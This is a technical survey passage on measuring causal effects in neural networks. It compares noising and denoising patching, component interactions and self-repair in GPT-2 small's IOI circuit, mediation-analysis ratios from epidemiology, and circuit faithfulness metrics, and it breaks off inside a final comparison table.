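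Measuring effects by probability can also hide harmful heads. In one of Zhang and Nanda's IOI experiments, the correct name had a probability of only 0.03 in the reference run, so no patch could lower it by more than that. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average, which for a harmful head meant an effect below about −0.027. The negative name mover L11H10 had an effect of −0.022, so they detected it with the logit difference but not with probability. They tested only denoising. In a noising experiment, the probability would start from its value on the main input, and resetting a harmful head could raise it.

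Some interactions do not depend on the choice of scale. Switching between scales that preserve the order of outcomes can change the size of an effect, but not its sign or whether it is zero. In the redundant toy network, denoising M has an effect and noising it has none on every such scale. The difference in sign also persists for any pair of prompts on which L9H6 helps under denoising and hurts under noising, as it does on average. A difference in sign between denoising and noising, or a zero in only one of them, is therefore stronger evidence about the mechanism than a difference in size.

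### Which number to report

One proposal is to choose between noising and denoising according to the question being asked. *reward-lens* (2026) describes a software library for studying reward models, which score a language model's responses by how much people would like them. The library uses noising by default, to find components that must stay intact, and offers denoising to find components that can reverse the model's preference on their own. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) likewise treats noising as a test of necessity and denoising as a test of sufficiency.

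This works well when the question is about a particular intervention. Somebody who plans to remove L9H9 from the model should expect to lose about 0.3 logits on this task if removal acts like noising, and its pure indirect effect of 2.575 is not relevant. But the measured intervention has to match the planned one. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) analyses a model in which several components feed one decision. The effect of patching a component depends on how much its activation differs between two inputs, while the effect of ablating its weights depends on its activation on one input, and neither quantity limits the other. If several components each carry enough of the difference to flip the decision, patching any one of them flips it, even when ablating any one of them changes nothing.

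"Necessary" and "sufficient" are less helpful when the two inputs have equal standing. In the Eiffel Tower and Colosseum example, only convention makes one prompt the main input. Swapping the prompts turns noising into denoising, so a component that was necessary for "Paris" over "Rome" becomes sufficient for "Rome" over "Paris". The terms are also rather poorly suited to the common question of which heads belong to a circuit. On IOI, a researcher who patched in only one direction would miss either the heads that detect the repeated name or several of the heads that can supply the answer.

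*Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) therefore proposes combining the components found by noising with those found by denoising, which covers the inputs of both AND and OR gates. The two scores are worth keeping alongside the combined list because they show which kind of gate a component resembles. Averaging them would lose this information, since the average, α + γ/2, is 1/2 for both gates, the same value the regression gave.

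Vaidyanathan and colleagues, following Ikram and VanderWeele, would report the interaction separately. For a single pair of prompts this adds no information to the two effects, because any two of the three numbers determine the third. Surveying the heads in both directions takes about twice as many passes as surveying them in one, but computing the interaction then takes only a subtraction. Reporting it separately makes it obvious when an effect depends on the rest of the network. L9H9's effect of 0.294 looks like the score of a minor head on its own, but an interaction of −2.281 is hard to overlook.

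Using very similar prompts can nearly remove the interaction, as swapping the names does on IOI, but the two effects then agree because neither measures the detection of a repeated name. Noising with the swapped names leaves all four induction heads out of the top 26, including L5H5, which ranks second when the reference input has three unrelated names.

Reporting both effects and their difference is the best default, because it takes little computation and doesn't require choosing one interpretation of "the effect through M". However, the sign of the interaction does not show whether a head helps or harms the model. L5H5 and L10H7 both have positive interactions, but L5H5 helps the model when the rest of the circuit is active, while L10H7 harms it in either state, though less in the main run. A negative interaction also does not identify which components a head is redundant with. The backup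 heads L10H10, L10H1 and L9H0 all have negative interactions, but disabling all three name movers changes each backup head's total indirect effect by at most 0.02, so redundancy with the name movers cannot explain these interactions.

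## Effects of several components that do not add up

A researcher has to change several components at once to find out which ones a head interacts with, and the effects of changing each one separately often do not add up to the effect of changing them together. Epidemiologists have the same problem when a treatment works through several mediators.

*Semaglutide and cardiovascular risk reduction* (Colhoun, Lincoff and colleagues, 2026) analysed a trial of 17,604 people with cardiovascular disease and a high body mass index but no diabetes. The weight-loss drug semaglutide lowered their risk of heart attack, stroke or cardiovascular death by 20%. When the researchers analysed each mediator separately, they estimated that waist circumference accounted for 64.0% of the benefit, a marker of inflammation 42.1%, blood sugar 29.0% and body weight 19.5%. These four shares alone add up to 154.6%. With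 all twelve candidate mediators in one model, the joint share was only 31.4%, and it rose to 46.0% when the researchers left out weight and waist circumference.

Chance could account for much of this, since the 95% confidence interval for the joint share runs from −30.1% to 143.6%. But the shares need not add up even with perfect data. Suppose a drug lowers weight, lower weight reduces blood sugar, and only blood sugar affects the heart directly. Weight and blood sugar then each carry 100% of the drug's effect on the heart, and together they also carry 100%. *Mendelian randomisation for mediation analysis* describes two ways to calculate a combined effect. One adds up the mediators' separate effects. The other starts with the total effect and subtracts the direct effect that remains after controlling for all the mediators. In the drug example, the first method gives 200% and the second gives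 100%.

The effect attributed to each component can also depend on the order in which the components are switched from untreated to treated. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* considers how heavy drinking raises blood pressure through body mass index and a liver enzyme. If body mass index can affect the enzyme, there are four paths: one through each mediator alone, one through both, and one through neither. The effect of a path depends on whether each of the other three carries its treated or untreated value, so each path has eight possible effects. Choosing one effect per path gives 4,096 possible sums, but only 24 of them always equal the total effect, one for each order in which the four paths can be switched. With three mediators, there are eight paths and 40,320 orders.

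Exact interventions on a network can measure each of these path effects without assumptions about confounding, but they do not determine which order to use.

### Redundant and jointly necessary components

Two components, A and B, are enough to show both failures. They form an OR gate in the first network and an AND gate in the second. Ablating a component here means noising it, and the loss is how far the output falls.

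| Components ablated | Loss if either suffices | Loss if both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 0 | 1 |
| B alone | 0 | 1 |
| A and B together | 1 | 1 |
| Sum of the separate losses | 0 | 2 |

Ablating A and then B would assign the whole loss to B in the first network and to A in the second. Ablating B first would swap these assignments.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the difference between the joint loss and the sum of the separate losses the cross-component interaction. For two components, it is

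Y(A ablated) + Y(B ablated) − Y(both ablated) − Y(neither ablated).

This is +1 in the first network and −1 in the second. A positive value means that ablating one component increases the loss from ablating the other. The mediated interaction has the opposite sign, so it is negative for redundant components. The signs differ because the first quantity measures what happens when the rest of the network switches off, while the mediated interaction measures what happens when it switches on.

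Their theorem extends this to any set of components. The joint loss equals the sum of the separate losses, plus one interaction term for every pair, every group of three and every larger group. This identity is exact for any network, but the number of terms grows very quickly. A set of 26 heads has more than 67 million. Measuring all the pairs may not be enough. If any one of three components can produce the output, ablating one or two of them causes no loss, so every pair has an interaction of 0. The whole loss from ablating all three appears in the three-way term.

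### Disabling the IOI circuit

Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested this in GPT-2 small with the same 1,000 pairs of IOI prompts that they used to compare single heads.

| Heads ablated | Fall in logit difference |
|---|---|
| All 144 heads | 3.68 |
| The 26 heads in the circuit | 4.75 |
| The 118 heads outside the circuit | 1.44 |

Ablating every head therefore does less damage than ablating only the circuit, both on average and in 860 of the 1,000 pairs. The cross-interaction between the circuit and the other heads is −2.52. While the circuit is intact, the other heads help, and ablating them lowers the logit difference by 1.44. Once the circuit is ablated, they push the model towards the wrong name, and ablating them raises the logit difference by 1.08. This does not happen in either of the two simple networks, because their components are never harmful.

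*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) had already reported other evidence that the IOI circuit does not contain the whole mechanism. If it did, the performance of the network without the circuit should be statistically independent of the full model's performance on the same prompts. The circuit failed this test. It also failed strict tests of whether it performs as well as the full model and whether all its connections are needed.

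Inside the circuit, the separate losses of the 26 heads add up to 5.66, fairly close to the joint loss of 4.75, because large interactions with opposite signs partly cancel. All 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head with a duplicate token, induction or previous token head have negative interactions. The strongest is between S-inhibition head L8H6 and induction head L5H5. Ablating them separately causes losses of 1.21 and 1.08, but ablating both causes a loss of 1.79 instead of 2.30. L8H6 uses information that L5H5 helps to supply, so much of L5H5's output is no longer used once L8H6 is ablated.

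Some backup heads show the reverse. Ablating L10H2 harms the answer by only 0.05 in the intact model but by 0.31 after all three name movers have been ablated. L10H6 and L11H9 also become more important, by 0.10 and 0.07. L11H2 harms the answer by 0.36 in the intact model but helps it by 0.24 once the name movers are ablated. L10H10, L10H1 and L9H0 hardly respond, so the label "backup" covers heads that behave quite differently. Wang and colleagues applied it to eight heads whose direct effect passed a 2% threshold after they disabled the name movers, and described this choice as arbitrary.

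Two heads can have a positive interaction without being redundant. L8H6 and the negative name mover L10H7 have an interaction of +0.63, larger than that of any backup head with the name movers. L10H7 lowers the logit difference by 1.25 in the intact model but by only 0.62 without L8H6. About half of L10H7's negative effect therefore depends on L8H6, although the two heads have different functions.

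Measuring cross-interactions can also correct an earlier account of a circuit. In the greater-than task, Hanna and colleagues had described GPT-2 small's early MLPs as a chain in which each relies on those before it, except that MLP2 does not rely on MLP1. A pure chain should give only negative interactions, because ablating an early link removes input from the later ones. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating MLP1 reduced performance by 0.374, ablating MLP2 reduced it by 0.517, and ablating both reduced it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the separate reductions. MLP2 and MLP3 also had a positive interaction of 0.134, so MLP2 seems to share some of its function with each of its neighbours.

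### Self-repair and counterweights

Researchers first studied many of these interactions under the name "self-repair". Wang and colleagues found backup heads in GPT-2 small and suspected that they resulted from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns to work without them. McGrath and colleagues then found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout, so self-repair does not require dropout.

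"The Hydra Effect" used 1,209 prompts that ask for facts, such as which sport a person plays. For each layer, it compared the layer's direct contribution to the logit of the model's preferred token with how much that logit fell when the layer's output was replaced. The fall should be at least as large as the direct contribution, since later layers also lose input they need, but it was usually smaller. After an attention layer was ablated, a later attention layer often contributed more, and late MLPs, which normally push the preferred token's logit down, pushed it down less. In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

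The second response can occur without any component taking over what the ablated one did. Suppose a head adds 4 logits and a later MLP always subtracts half of what the head adds, so the output is 2. Ablating the head also removes the subtraction, so the output falls by 2 instead of 4. The MLP follows the same rule before and after the ablation, even though it appears to repair half of the damage.

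*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that apparent self-repair is partly the release of such counterweights, which already oppose the answer in the unmodified model. On IOI, seven heads followed the paper's rule relating a head's response to the size of the intervention, and all seven were counterweights. This is good evidence about those seven heads, but heads that do not follow the rule could still be true backups. The paper also cites Rushing and Nanda, who attributed part of self-repair to layer normalisation. If an ablation shrinks the residual stream, normalisation scales up the remaining components' outputs.

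True backups and counterweights can also operate together. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten heads that retrieve information from the prompt, one after another, from the model Pythia-410M. As more were removed, the backup heads contributed more and the heads that suppress copying opposed the answer less. By the tenth removal, almost no suppression remained. In another test, the retrieval heads stayed in place but selected later heads no longer received their output directly. The backup heads did not contribute more, so losing this direct input does not trigger them.

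### Causes that show no effect when removed

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) connects these findings to an old problem in the philosophy of causation. On a simple counterfactual account, one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. If Suzy and Billy throw rocks that hit a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it, then neither rock counts as a cause on this account. Philosophers call this overdetermination. In a related case, preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later.

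The network in which either component suffices is a case of overdetermination. A backup head is a case of preemption because it acts only when another head fails. Suppose head X adds 4 to a logit, and its backup adds 3 only when X is missing. Ablating X lowers the logit by 1, ablating the backup leaves it unchanged, and ablating both lowers it by 4.

Mueller writes that single ablations would find the first cause in a case of preemption and miss only the backup. This is true of X only because its backup is incomplete. A backup that added 4 logits would hide X as well. The finding that self-repair restores only about 70% of the loss therefore matters to anyone who relies on single ablations.

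It is less clear how often complete overdetermination occurs in language models. Mueller noted in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated it there, and that components with similar effects usually each add something measurable. In the greater-than results, for example, MLP1 and MLP2 overlap but each still has a clear effect of its own. Partial overlap can still mislead, because researchers often keep only components whose effects exceed a threshold, and a component whose effect has shrunk below it is left out of the circuit. Mueller adds that some kinds of information may be stored more redundantly than others, in which case the omissions would not be random.

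Exact interventions let researchers rerun a network with any combination of components on or off. Mueller recommends also activating components that are off, as denoising does. This finds both components in an overdetermined network, where either one is enough to produce the output. But each component then has an effect of 1, and their joint effect is also 1, so researchers still have to decide how to divide the effect between them.

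### Choosing how to divide a joint effect

There are several ways to report the effect of a group. The table applies four of them to the two simple networks.

| Method | Result if either suffices | Result if both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Group ablation | Joint loss of 1, undivided | Joint loss of 1, undivided |
| Shapley value | 1/2 for each component | 1/2 for each component |
| Interventional indirect effects | 1 for each, remainder of −1 | 0 for each, remainder of 1 |
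| Redundancy and synergy | Redundancy of 1 for each | Synergy of 1 for each |

The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, gives each component its average contribution over all the orders in which the components could be added, so the shares always sum to the total. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) uses it to divide the importance of an attention head among its queries and keys, which determine where the head attends, and its values, which determine what it copies. These three parts require eight runs, one for each combination of main and reference activations. The number of runs doubles with each added part. For all 144 heads of GPT-2 small it would be about 2 × 10⁴³, so researchers would have to sample orders instead.

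*Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* proposes a similar summary, the average of its 24 decompositions, which gives the same weights as the Shapley value with the four paths as players. According to the paper, this average has no known intuitive interpretation when there are two or more mediators. The paper recommends reporting how much the averaged effects vary.

That advice also applies to networks. The Shapley value treats every order as equally relevant by convention, and a researcher cannot measure whether that is right. In the preemption example, it gives 2.5 to X and 1.5 to the backup, although the backup did nothing in the original run. On IOI, it would give about 3.5 of the total loss of 3.68 to the circuit and 0.2 to the other heads. The 0.2 is the average of a benefit of 1.44 in one order and a harm of about 1.08 in the other.

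Interventional indirect effects do not assign all of the joint effect to individual mediators. *Heterogeneous Indirect Effects for Multiple Mediators using Interventional Effect Models* (2019) explains that they appeal in studies of people because Vansteelandt and Daniel's version gives each mediator its own effect, adds one for the mediators' mutual dependence, and does not require analysts to know which mediator affects which. *Heterogeneous interventional indirect effects with multiple mediators* (2022) defines the effect through one mediator by comparing random draws from its treated and untreated distributions, while the other mediator's value comes from its own untreated distribution.

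For a single pair of prompts in a deterministic network, each draw has one possible value. If the researcher defines both components' effects in this way, the results are those in the table. Measuring B's effect with A at its main-input value would instead leave no remainder. The whole effect would then be credited to A if either component suffices and to B if both are needed, so the order of counting would matter again. With many prompts, random draws combine activations from different prompts, and Miles's objection to interventional effects applies again. The method takes few runs, roughly one per component for each set of draws, but it was designed for missing information that researchers can get from a network.

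Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, use interventional effects to change the network. They keep most of a trained model fixed and add new layers that pass its information through human-readable concepts, such as "climb" and "dive" for an aircraft controller. Training penalizes any difference between the total effect and the sum of the concepts' separate effects. This can make the explanation more nearly additive, but the explanation then describes the new layers and is not evidence that the original model's components were additive.

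*The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) objects to using one signed number for an interaction. The proof uses a network with three binary inputs that outputs 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Knowing one or two inputs does not help to predict the output, but all three together determine it. Some standard scores for pairs are 0 here, which misses the cooperation among the three inputs. Others are 1/4 or −1/4, which makes it look like an interaction between pairs.

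They instead measure how much a component improves the prediction when added to each set of other components. The component's uniqueness is its smallest gain. Its redundancy is its gain on its own minus its smallest gain, and its synergy is its largest gain minus its gain on its own. In the three-input network, each input has a synergy of 1/2 and no uniqueness or redundancy. Aghilar and colleagues limit the theorem to this kind of case. For two components, a signed cross-interaction is enough to distinguish the networks in the table, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues' theorem includes a term for groups of three.

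The three scores are most useful when a component is redundant with some components and cooperates with others, because a single total could hide this mix. Computing them exactly requires testing 2ⁿ combinations for n components. Aghilar and colleagues tested every combination for ten components in the IOI circuit, but with many more components they have to sample, which can overstate uniqueness. The scores also depend on which values replace the missing components. Because they use the smallest and largest gains, one unusual combination can determine the result. Nor do the scores split the total effect among the components. In the network where either component suffices, each has a redundancy of 1, although the total effect is also 1.

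Group ablation requires the fewest conventions because it does not divide the effect among the components. The researcher still has to choose the reference values and the groups. For most studies of circuits, it is best to report the joint loss, the separate losses and the difference between them. Testing every pair of GPT-2 small's heads is feasible, at 10,296 ablations per pair of prompts, but testing every group is not.

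*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) narrows the search by first ablating the heads already known to matter and then looking for heads whose importance has grown. This takes only about one further run per remaining head. For example, backup head L10H6 directly adds 0.07 to the logit difference in the intact model and 0.21 after the main name movers are ablated. There was reason to suspect this head even before any ablation, because it already attended strongly to the correct name. The method suits preemption, where single ablations can find an incomplete first cause. With complete overdetermination, single ablations may find no head to start from, so the researcher needs denoising or attention patterns to choose which heads to ablate together.

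## Proportion mediated and circuit faithfulness as ratios

The shares in the semaglutide trial, such as 64.0% for waist circumference, are proportions mediated, meaning the indirect effect divided by the total effect. *Statistical properties of four effect-size measures for mediation models* (Miočević, O'Rourke and colleagues, 2017) reports a literature search in which most mediation studies gave no effect size, and the rest used only the proportion mediated or the ratio of the indirect to the direct effect. Interpretability researchers compute a similar ratio, usually called "faithfulness", to judge how much of a model's behaviour a circuit reproduces.

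### Opposing effects and a small total

Suppose α is 3 and γ is 0 in the toy network. The indirect effect is then 3, the direct effect is β and the total effect is 3 + β.

| Direct effect | Total effect | Proportion mediated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 75% |
| −1 | 2 | 150% |
| −2.9 | 0.1 | 3,000% |
| −3 | 0 | undefined |
| −3.1 | −0.1 | −3,000% |
| −9 | −6 | −50% |

The indirect effect is the same in every row. When β goes from −2.9 to −3.1, the direct effect changes by only 0.2, but the proportion mediated jumps from 3,000% to −3,000%.

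Statisticians call it suppression, or inconsistent mediation, when the direct and indirect effects have opposite signs. Without interaction, the proportion mediated is then above 100% if the indirect effect is larger in magnitude and negative if the direct effect is. It becomes very large in magnitude when the two effects nearly cancel.

*Quantifying Inconsistent Mediation* (Sium, Shafee and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example from a programme to discourage steroid use among American high school football players. Overall, the programme lowered players' intentions to use steroids by 0.139. But it also increased the number of reasons for using them, which raised intentions by 0.042. The direct effect was therefore −0.181 and the proportion mediated was −30%, which can't be read as a share of the benefit. The direct and indirect effects are easy to interpret, and the programme's designers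 can see from them that one part of it worked against the rest.

A value between 0% and 100% can also mislead. A mediator that carries 0.0009 of a total effect of 0.001 has a share of 90%, although both effects may be too small to matter. *Mediation analysis methods used in observational research* recommends against computing the proportion mediated when effects are that small. Over a third of the studies in that review reported the proportion mediated.

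### What a larger sample can fix

In studies of people, researchers have to estimate both the numerator and the denominator of the proportion mediated. *A Simulation Study of Mediated Effect Measures* (MacKinnon, Warsi and Dwyer, 1995) simulated 64 combinations of effects at eight sample sizes, from 10 to 5,000, and found that accurate estimates of the proportion required at least 500 observations. Twenty-one papers in the review of observational research computed it with fewer.

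Even 500 observations can be far too few if the direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Sium and colleagues simulated a direct effect of 0.40 and an indirect effect of −0.38, which gives a total effect of 0.02 and a true proportion mediated of −19. Across 10,000 simulated datasets of 500 observations each, the estimates ranged from about −13,786 to 24,333, with a median of −4.38. When the two effects had the same sign and the true proportion was 0.33, all the estimates fell between 0.17 and 0.56.

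The difference comes from the denominator, the total effect. With 500 observations, the standard error of the total effect in this simulation is about 0.056, almost three times the effect itself. The estimated total effect has the wrong sign in roughly 36% of datasets, which reverses the sign of the ratio, and in others it is very close to zero. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the total effect would require nearly 400,000 observations.

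A neural network does not have this problem for a given prompt. If patching gives an indirect effect of −0.38 and a total effect of 0.02, the ratio is −19 every time. Estimating the indirect effect with attribution patching reintroduces some of the instability, because dividing by a small total effect magnifies the estimation error. If the total effect is 0.1, an error of 0.05 in the indirect effect changes the ratio by 0.5.

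A ratio of −19 is not a proportion, even when it is computed exactly. It means that the indirect effect is 19 times as large as the total effect and has the opposite sign. It does not measure how much of the total effect passes through the mediator, because that question assumes that the parts add up to the whole without cancelling. This problem remains even if a psychologist collects more data or an interpretability researcher has full access to the network.

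### A suppressed step that outranks a pure mediator

Mahale ran into the same problem with agents. He had pre-registered a statistic that ranked steps by the size of their mediated effect divided by the size of their total effect. His example modifies the earlier chain, in which an execution step usually copies a retrieval. The outcome is now 0.2 times the retrieval minus 0.8 times the execution. In the run he analyses, the retrieval and execution are both 1, so the outcome is −0.6.

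Suppose we redraw the retrieval, with equal chances of 0 and 1, and reuse the original noise in the later steps. The execution copies the new value, so the outcome is either 0 or −0.6. The average is −0.3, so the total effect is +0.30. If the execution instead stays at 1, the outcome is −0.8 or −0.6, with an average of −0.7, so the direct effect is −0.10. The mediated effect is the total effect minus the direct effect, or +0.40, and the proportion mediated is 0.40/0.30, or 4/3.

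A pure mediator acts only through later steps, so its share is exactly 1. Ranking by share would put this retrieval above a pure mediator, even though the retrieval's direct effect opposes its total effect. Whenever the two effects are opposed, the share exceeds 1 by the size of the direct effect divided by the size of the total effect, so stronger opposition means a higher rank. Mahale thinks this could easily happen in practice. For example, a retrieved document might directly support approving an application but also cause a later verification step to raise a flag.

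Taking absolute values, as Mahale's statistic did, can also hide suppression. If the direct effect is 3 and the mediated effect is −1, the total effect is 2 and the share is 50%, which looks ordinary. The steroid programme would get a share of 30%, which also looks ordinary.

### Faithfulness as a share of the model's performance

For circuits, the usual ratio is

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)).

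Here m is a task score such as the logit difference, M is the full model, C is the circuit run with everything outside it ablated, and ∅ is the model with all components ablated. A circuit scores 0 if it does no better than the fully ablated model and 1 if it matches the full model.

In the toy network, faithfulness can exactly equal the proportion mediated. If the circuit contains only the mediator and ablation sets the bypass to its reference value, the circuit's output is α, the fully ablated output is 0 and the full output is α + β + γ. Faithfulness is then α / (α + β + γ), which is the pure indirect effect divided by the total effect.

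The two ratios differ when a component in the circuit depends on one outside it. Suppose component P copies the input, component R copies P, and the output equals R. Denoising R restores the whole output, so R's proportion mediated is 100%. But a circuit containing only R has a faithfulness of 0, because ablating P changes R's input. Patching gives a component the activation it had in the main run, whereas a circuit's components recompute theirs from partly ablated inputs.

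Faithfulness can also fall below 0 or above 1. It exceeds 1 when a circuit outperforms the full model. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition* (Hsu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) explains that this can happen if the circuit leaves out heads that work against the task. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), a circuit found on IOI prompts with three people scored −0.85 on prompts of the same kind. The group knockouts of the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small imply a faithfulness of 61% for its 26 heads and −29% for the other 118, so the two shares add up to only 32%.

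*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) tested the IOI circuit on prompts in which the correct name, like the incorrect one, appears more than once, for example by adding "Mary was happy". It divided the circuit's logit difference by the full model's, without subtracting an ablated baseline.

| How often the correct name appears | Full model | Circuit | Ratio | Circuit minus model |
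|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 | −0.365 |
| Twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 | 0.604 |
| Three times | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 | 1.947 |

As the number of appearances of "Mary" goes from one to three, the circuit's score hardly changes, and the ratio rises mainly because the model does worse. The high ratio still reflects a real failure of the circuit to match the model. Nainani and colleagues trace this failure to the ablation, which removes the paths that would detect the repetition of "Mary". The circuit therefore suppresses only "John", so the task is easier for the circuit than for the full model.

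In other cases, an extreme value means little because the denominator is tiny. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) scored circuits on single prompts and found some extremely poor values for this reason, although the circuit's logits were not very different from the model's on those prompts. *Query Circuits* (2025), which looks for the circuit behind a model's answer to one question, also found normalised faithfulness unreliable on general datasets such as MMLU, a collection of exam questions. Readers cannot tell from a ratio of 2.6 alone whether the circuit is off by two logits or by a twentieth of one.

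### Averaging ratios and dividing averages

Averaging effects across prompts before dividing can reduce the influence of tiny denominators. Suppose a component has an indirect effect of 2 on one prompt, where the total effect is 4, and 0.3 on another, where the total effect is 0.1. The proportions mediated are 50% and 300%, which average 175%. Dividing the average indirect effect by the average total effect gives 1.15/2.05, or 56%.

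Both figures are calculated correctly. Dividing the averages weights each prompt's share by its total effect, so the prompt with a total effect of 4 counts 40 times as much as the other. This weighting is suitable for measuring how much of the model's overall performance on the dataset passes through the component, but the result is a poor guide to the share for a typical prompt. Hsu and colleagues use this version, averaging m over the dataset for the circuit, the ablated model and the full model.

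Averaging the effects before dividing helps only if the total effects mostly have the same sign. Suppose two prompts have total effects of 4 and −3.9 and indirect effects of 2 and −1. The proportions mediated are 50% and 26%, but dividing the average indirect effect by the average total effect gives 1,000%, because the total effects nearly cancel. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* reports negative denominators only on very rare prompts where the full model favours the wrong answer. They could be much more common on harder tasks, where the model is often wrong.

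Averages can also hide errors in the circuit. If a circuit's logit difference is 1 too high on half the prompts and 1 too low on the rest, its average matches the model's and its faithfulness is 100%. Shi and colleagues avoid this by taking the absolute or squared difference between the model's score and the circuit's score on each prompt, then averaging. Their measure would be 1 here, and a perfect match would give 0.

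Difference scores of this kind have no denominator that could approach zero and make them very large. But they have units. A gap of 0.5 logits is small if the full model scores 4 logits above the ablated one and large if it scores 0.1 above it, which makes it hard to compare circuits for different tasks. Within one dataset, dividing averages doesn't change how two circuits rank. Both circuits have the same baseline and denominator, so if the denominator is positive, the circuit with the higher average score also has the higher faithfulness. The circuit whose faithfulness is closer to 1 also has an average closer to the model's.

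### Two goals for a circuit

Whether 1.2 is a better score than 0.9 depends on what the circuit is for. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, point out that researchers use "faithfulness" for two aims. Some want the components that help the model do the task, and others want every component that affects the task, including harmful ones. The benchmark therefore has two metrics. Both start from f(C_k), the normalised faithfulness of a circuit that contains a proportion k of the model's edges, the connections between components:

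- The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under f(C_k) as k goes from 0 to 1. Higher is better.
- The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between f(C_k) and 1, which is the integral of |1 − f(C_k)|. Zero is best.

If one method's circuits scored 1.2 at every size and another's scored 0.9, the first would have the better CPR (1.2 versus 0.9), but the second would have the better CMD (0.1 versus 0.2, where lower is better). A method that leaves out the negative name movers can score better on CPR and worse on CMD.

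Mueller and colleagues measure f at ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the edges, and approximate the areas from these values. This avoids having to pick a single circuit size, which could favour one method over another. However, if a method's circuits score close to 1 at most sizes, about half of its CPR comes from circuits with more than half of the model's edges, even though researchers usually want small circuits. This affects CMD less, because the full model's faithfulness is 1 and the gap between f and 1 closes as circuits approach the full model.

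They prefer a ratio to a difference because 0 and 1 then have a clear meaning. They also accept that they cannot bound either metric, since nobody knows the best or worst possible values for a realistic network. The metrics can therefore be used to compare methods, but not to measure how much of the true mechanism a method has found.

The results show that choosing edges by their exact individual effects does not guarantee a good circuit. For IOI in GPT-2 small, exact patching gave a CMD of 0.02, compared with 0.75 for random circuits. In Qwen-2.5, it gave 0.49, while a gradient approximation reached 0.15. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons: they ran exact patching on fewer examples because it is slow, and the effects of ablating edges one at a time may not predict the effect of ablating many together.

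### When the score prefers the worse circuit

Removing the denominator doesn't make a faithfulness score reliable. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares pairs of circuits with the same number of components or edges. Its main faithfulness score is based on KL divergence, a measure of how far the circuit's output probabilities are from the model's. It then checks, on 100 new prompts per task, how often each circuit gives the same answer as the full model or, on the greater-than task, how often it answers with a later year. It counts a pair as misranked if the circuit with the better faithfulness score does worse on the new prompts.

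They first made circuits by swapping components in and out of known ones. On four tasks in pretrained language models, the score misranked 4.4% to 7.8% of the pairs of edited circuits when they replaced the ablated parts' activations with activations from other prompts. They then ran four automatic methods for finding circuits, and the score misranked 13.2% to 24.4% of the pairs of circuits found by the same method. An uninformative score would misrank about half.

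Most of these mistakes were small. With activations from other prompts, the preferred circuit matched the model's behaviour less often than the alternative by an average of only 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points, depending on the method. On a test of 100 prompts, one point corresponds to a single prompt, so some of the apparent mistakes may be noise. Some disagreement is also expected because the two measures capture different things. A tiny change in probability can flip a close answer, while a larger change elsewhere may leave the answer the same. Geng and colleagues acknowledge this and ask whether the difference is large enough to matter when choosing a circuit. It sometimes is, since 333 misranked pairs among the edited circuits for the four tasks had a gap of at least five points.

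Other scores did no better overall. In the pretrained models, KL divergence misranked 18.0% of the pairs of discovered circuits, the logit difference 16.4% and the probability difference 17.6%. So switching from a ratio to a difference would not solve this problem.

Geng and colleagues attribute the misranking to context distortion. Ablating everything outside a circuit alters the inputs to the components inside it, as happened to component R in the earlier example. The score can then rank a circuit higher because it works better with those altered inputs. To test this, they selected 100 pairs of circuits whose misranking persisted on new prompts, and restored some of the missing signals to their values in the intact model. In 96 pairs, the score then ranked the better circuit higher, both on the prompts used to choose the signals and on new ones. The search tried up to 50 sets of signals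 per pair and often restored many signals, which makes a reversal easier to find. But in 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups of missing connections was enough to correct the ranking. This is good evidence that altered inputs contribute to misranking in these selected pairs.

This criticism is specific to networks. Exact intervention lets researchers switch off everything outside a circuit to see what the circuit can do alone, but this also alters the inputs that the circuit's components receive. A statistician who estimates a proportion mediated does not isolate the mediator in this way.

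### Choosing what to report

The simplest fix is to report the effects without dividing them. The review of observational research suggests giving only the indirect effect and its confidence interval when the proportion mediated would be unstable or out of range. In a network, this means reporting the indirect, direct and total effects in logits. An indirect effect of 3 is easy to interpret alongside a direct effect of either −2.9 or −3.1.

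When the outcome has no natural unit, Miočević and colleagues recommend dividing the indirect effect by the standard deviation of the outcome. In their simulations, this gave less biased and more stable estimates than the proportion mediated. A patching study could divide by the standard deviation of the logit difference across prompts. That standard deviation does not shrink to zero just because two paths cancel, but the result would depend on the choice of prompts and would not be a share of the total effect.

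Sium and colleagues keep the idea of a share but change the denominator. Their mediated magnitude share is the size of the indirect effect divided by the sizes of the direct and indirect effects added together:

mediated magnitude share = |indirect| / (|direct| + |indirect|).

A second number, the degree of suppression, is the fraction of this combined size that cancels:

degree of suppression = 1 − |total| / (|direct| + |indirect|).

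Both lie between 0 and 1. Without suppression, the mediated magnitude share equals the proportion mediated.

| Case | Indirect | Direct | Proportion mediated | Mediated magnitude share | Degree of suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
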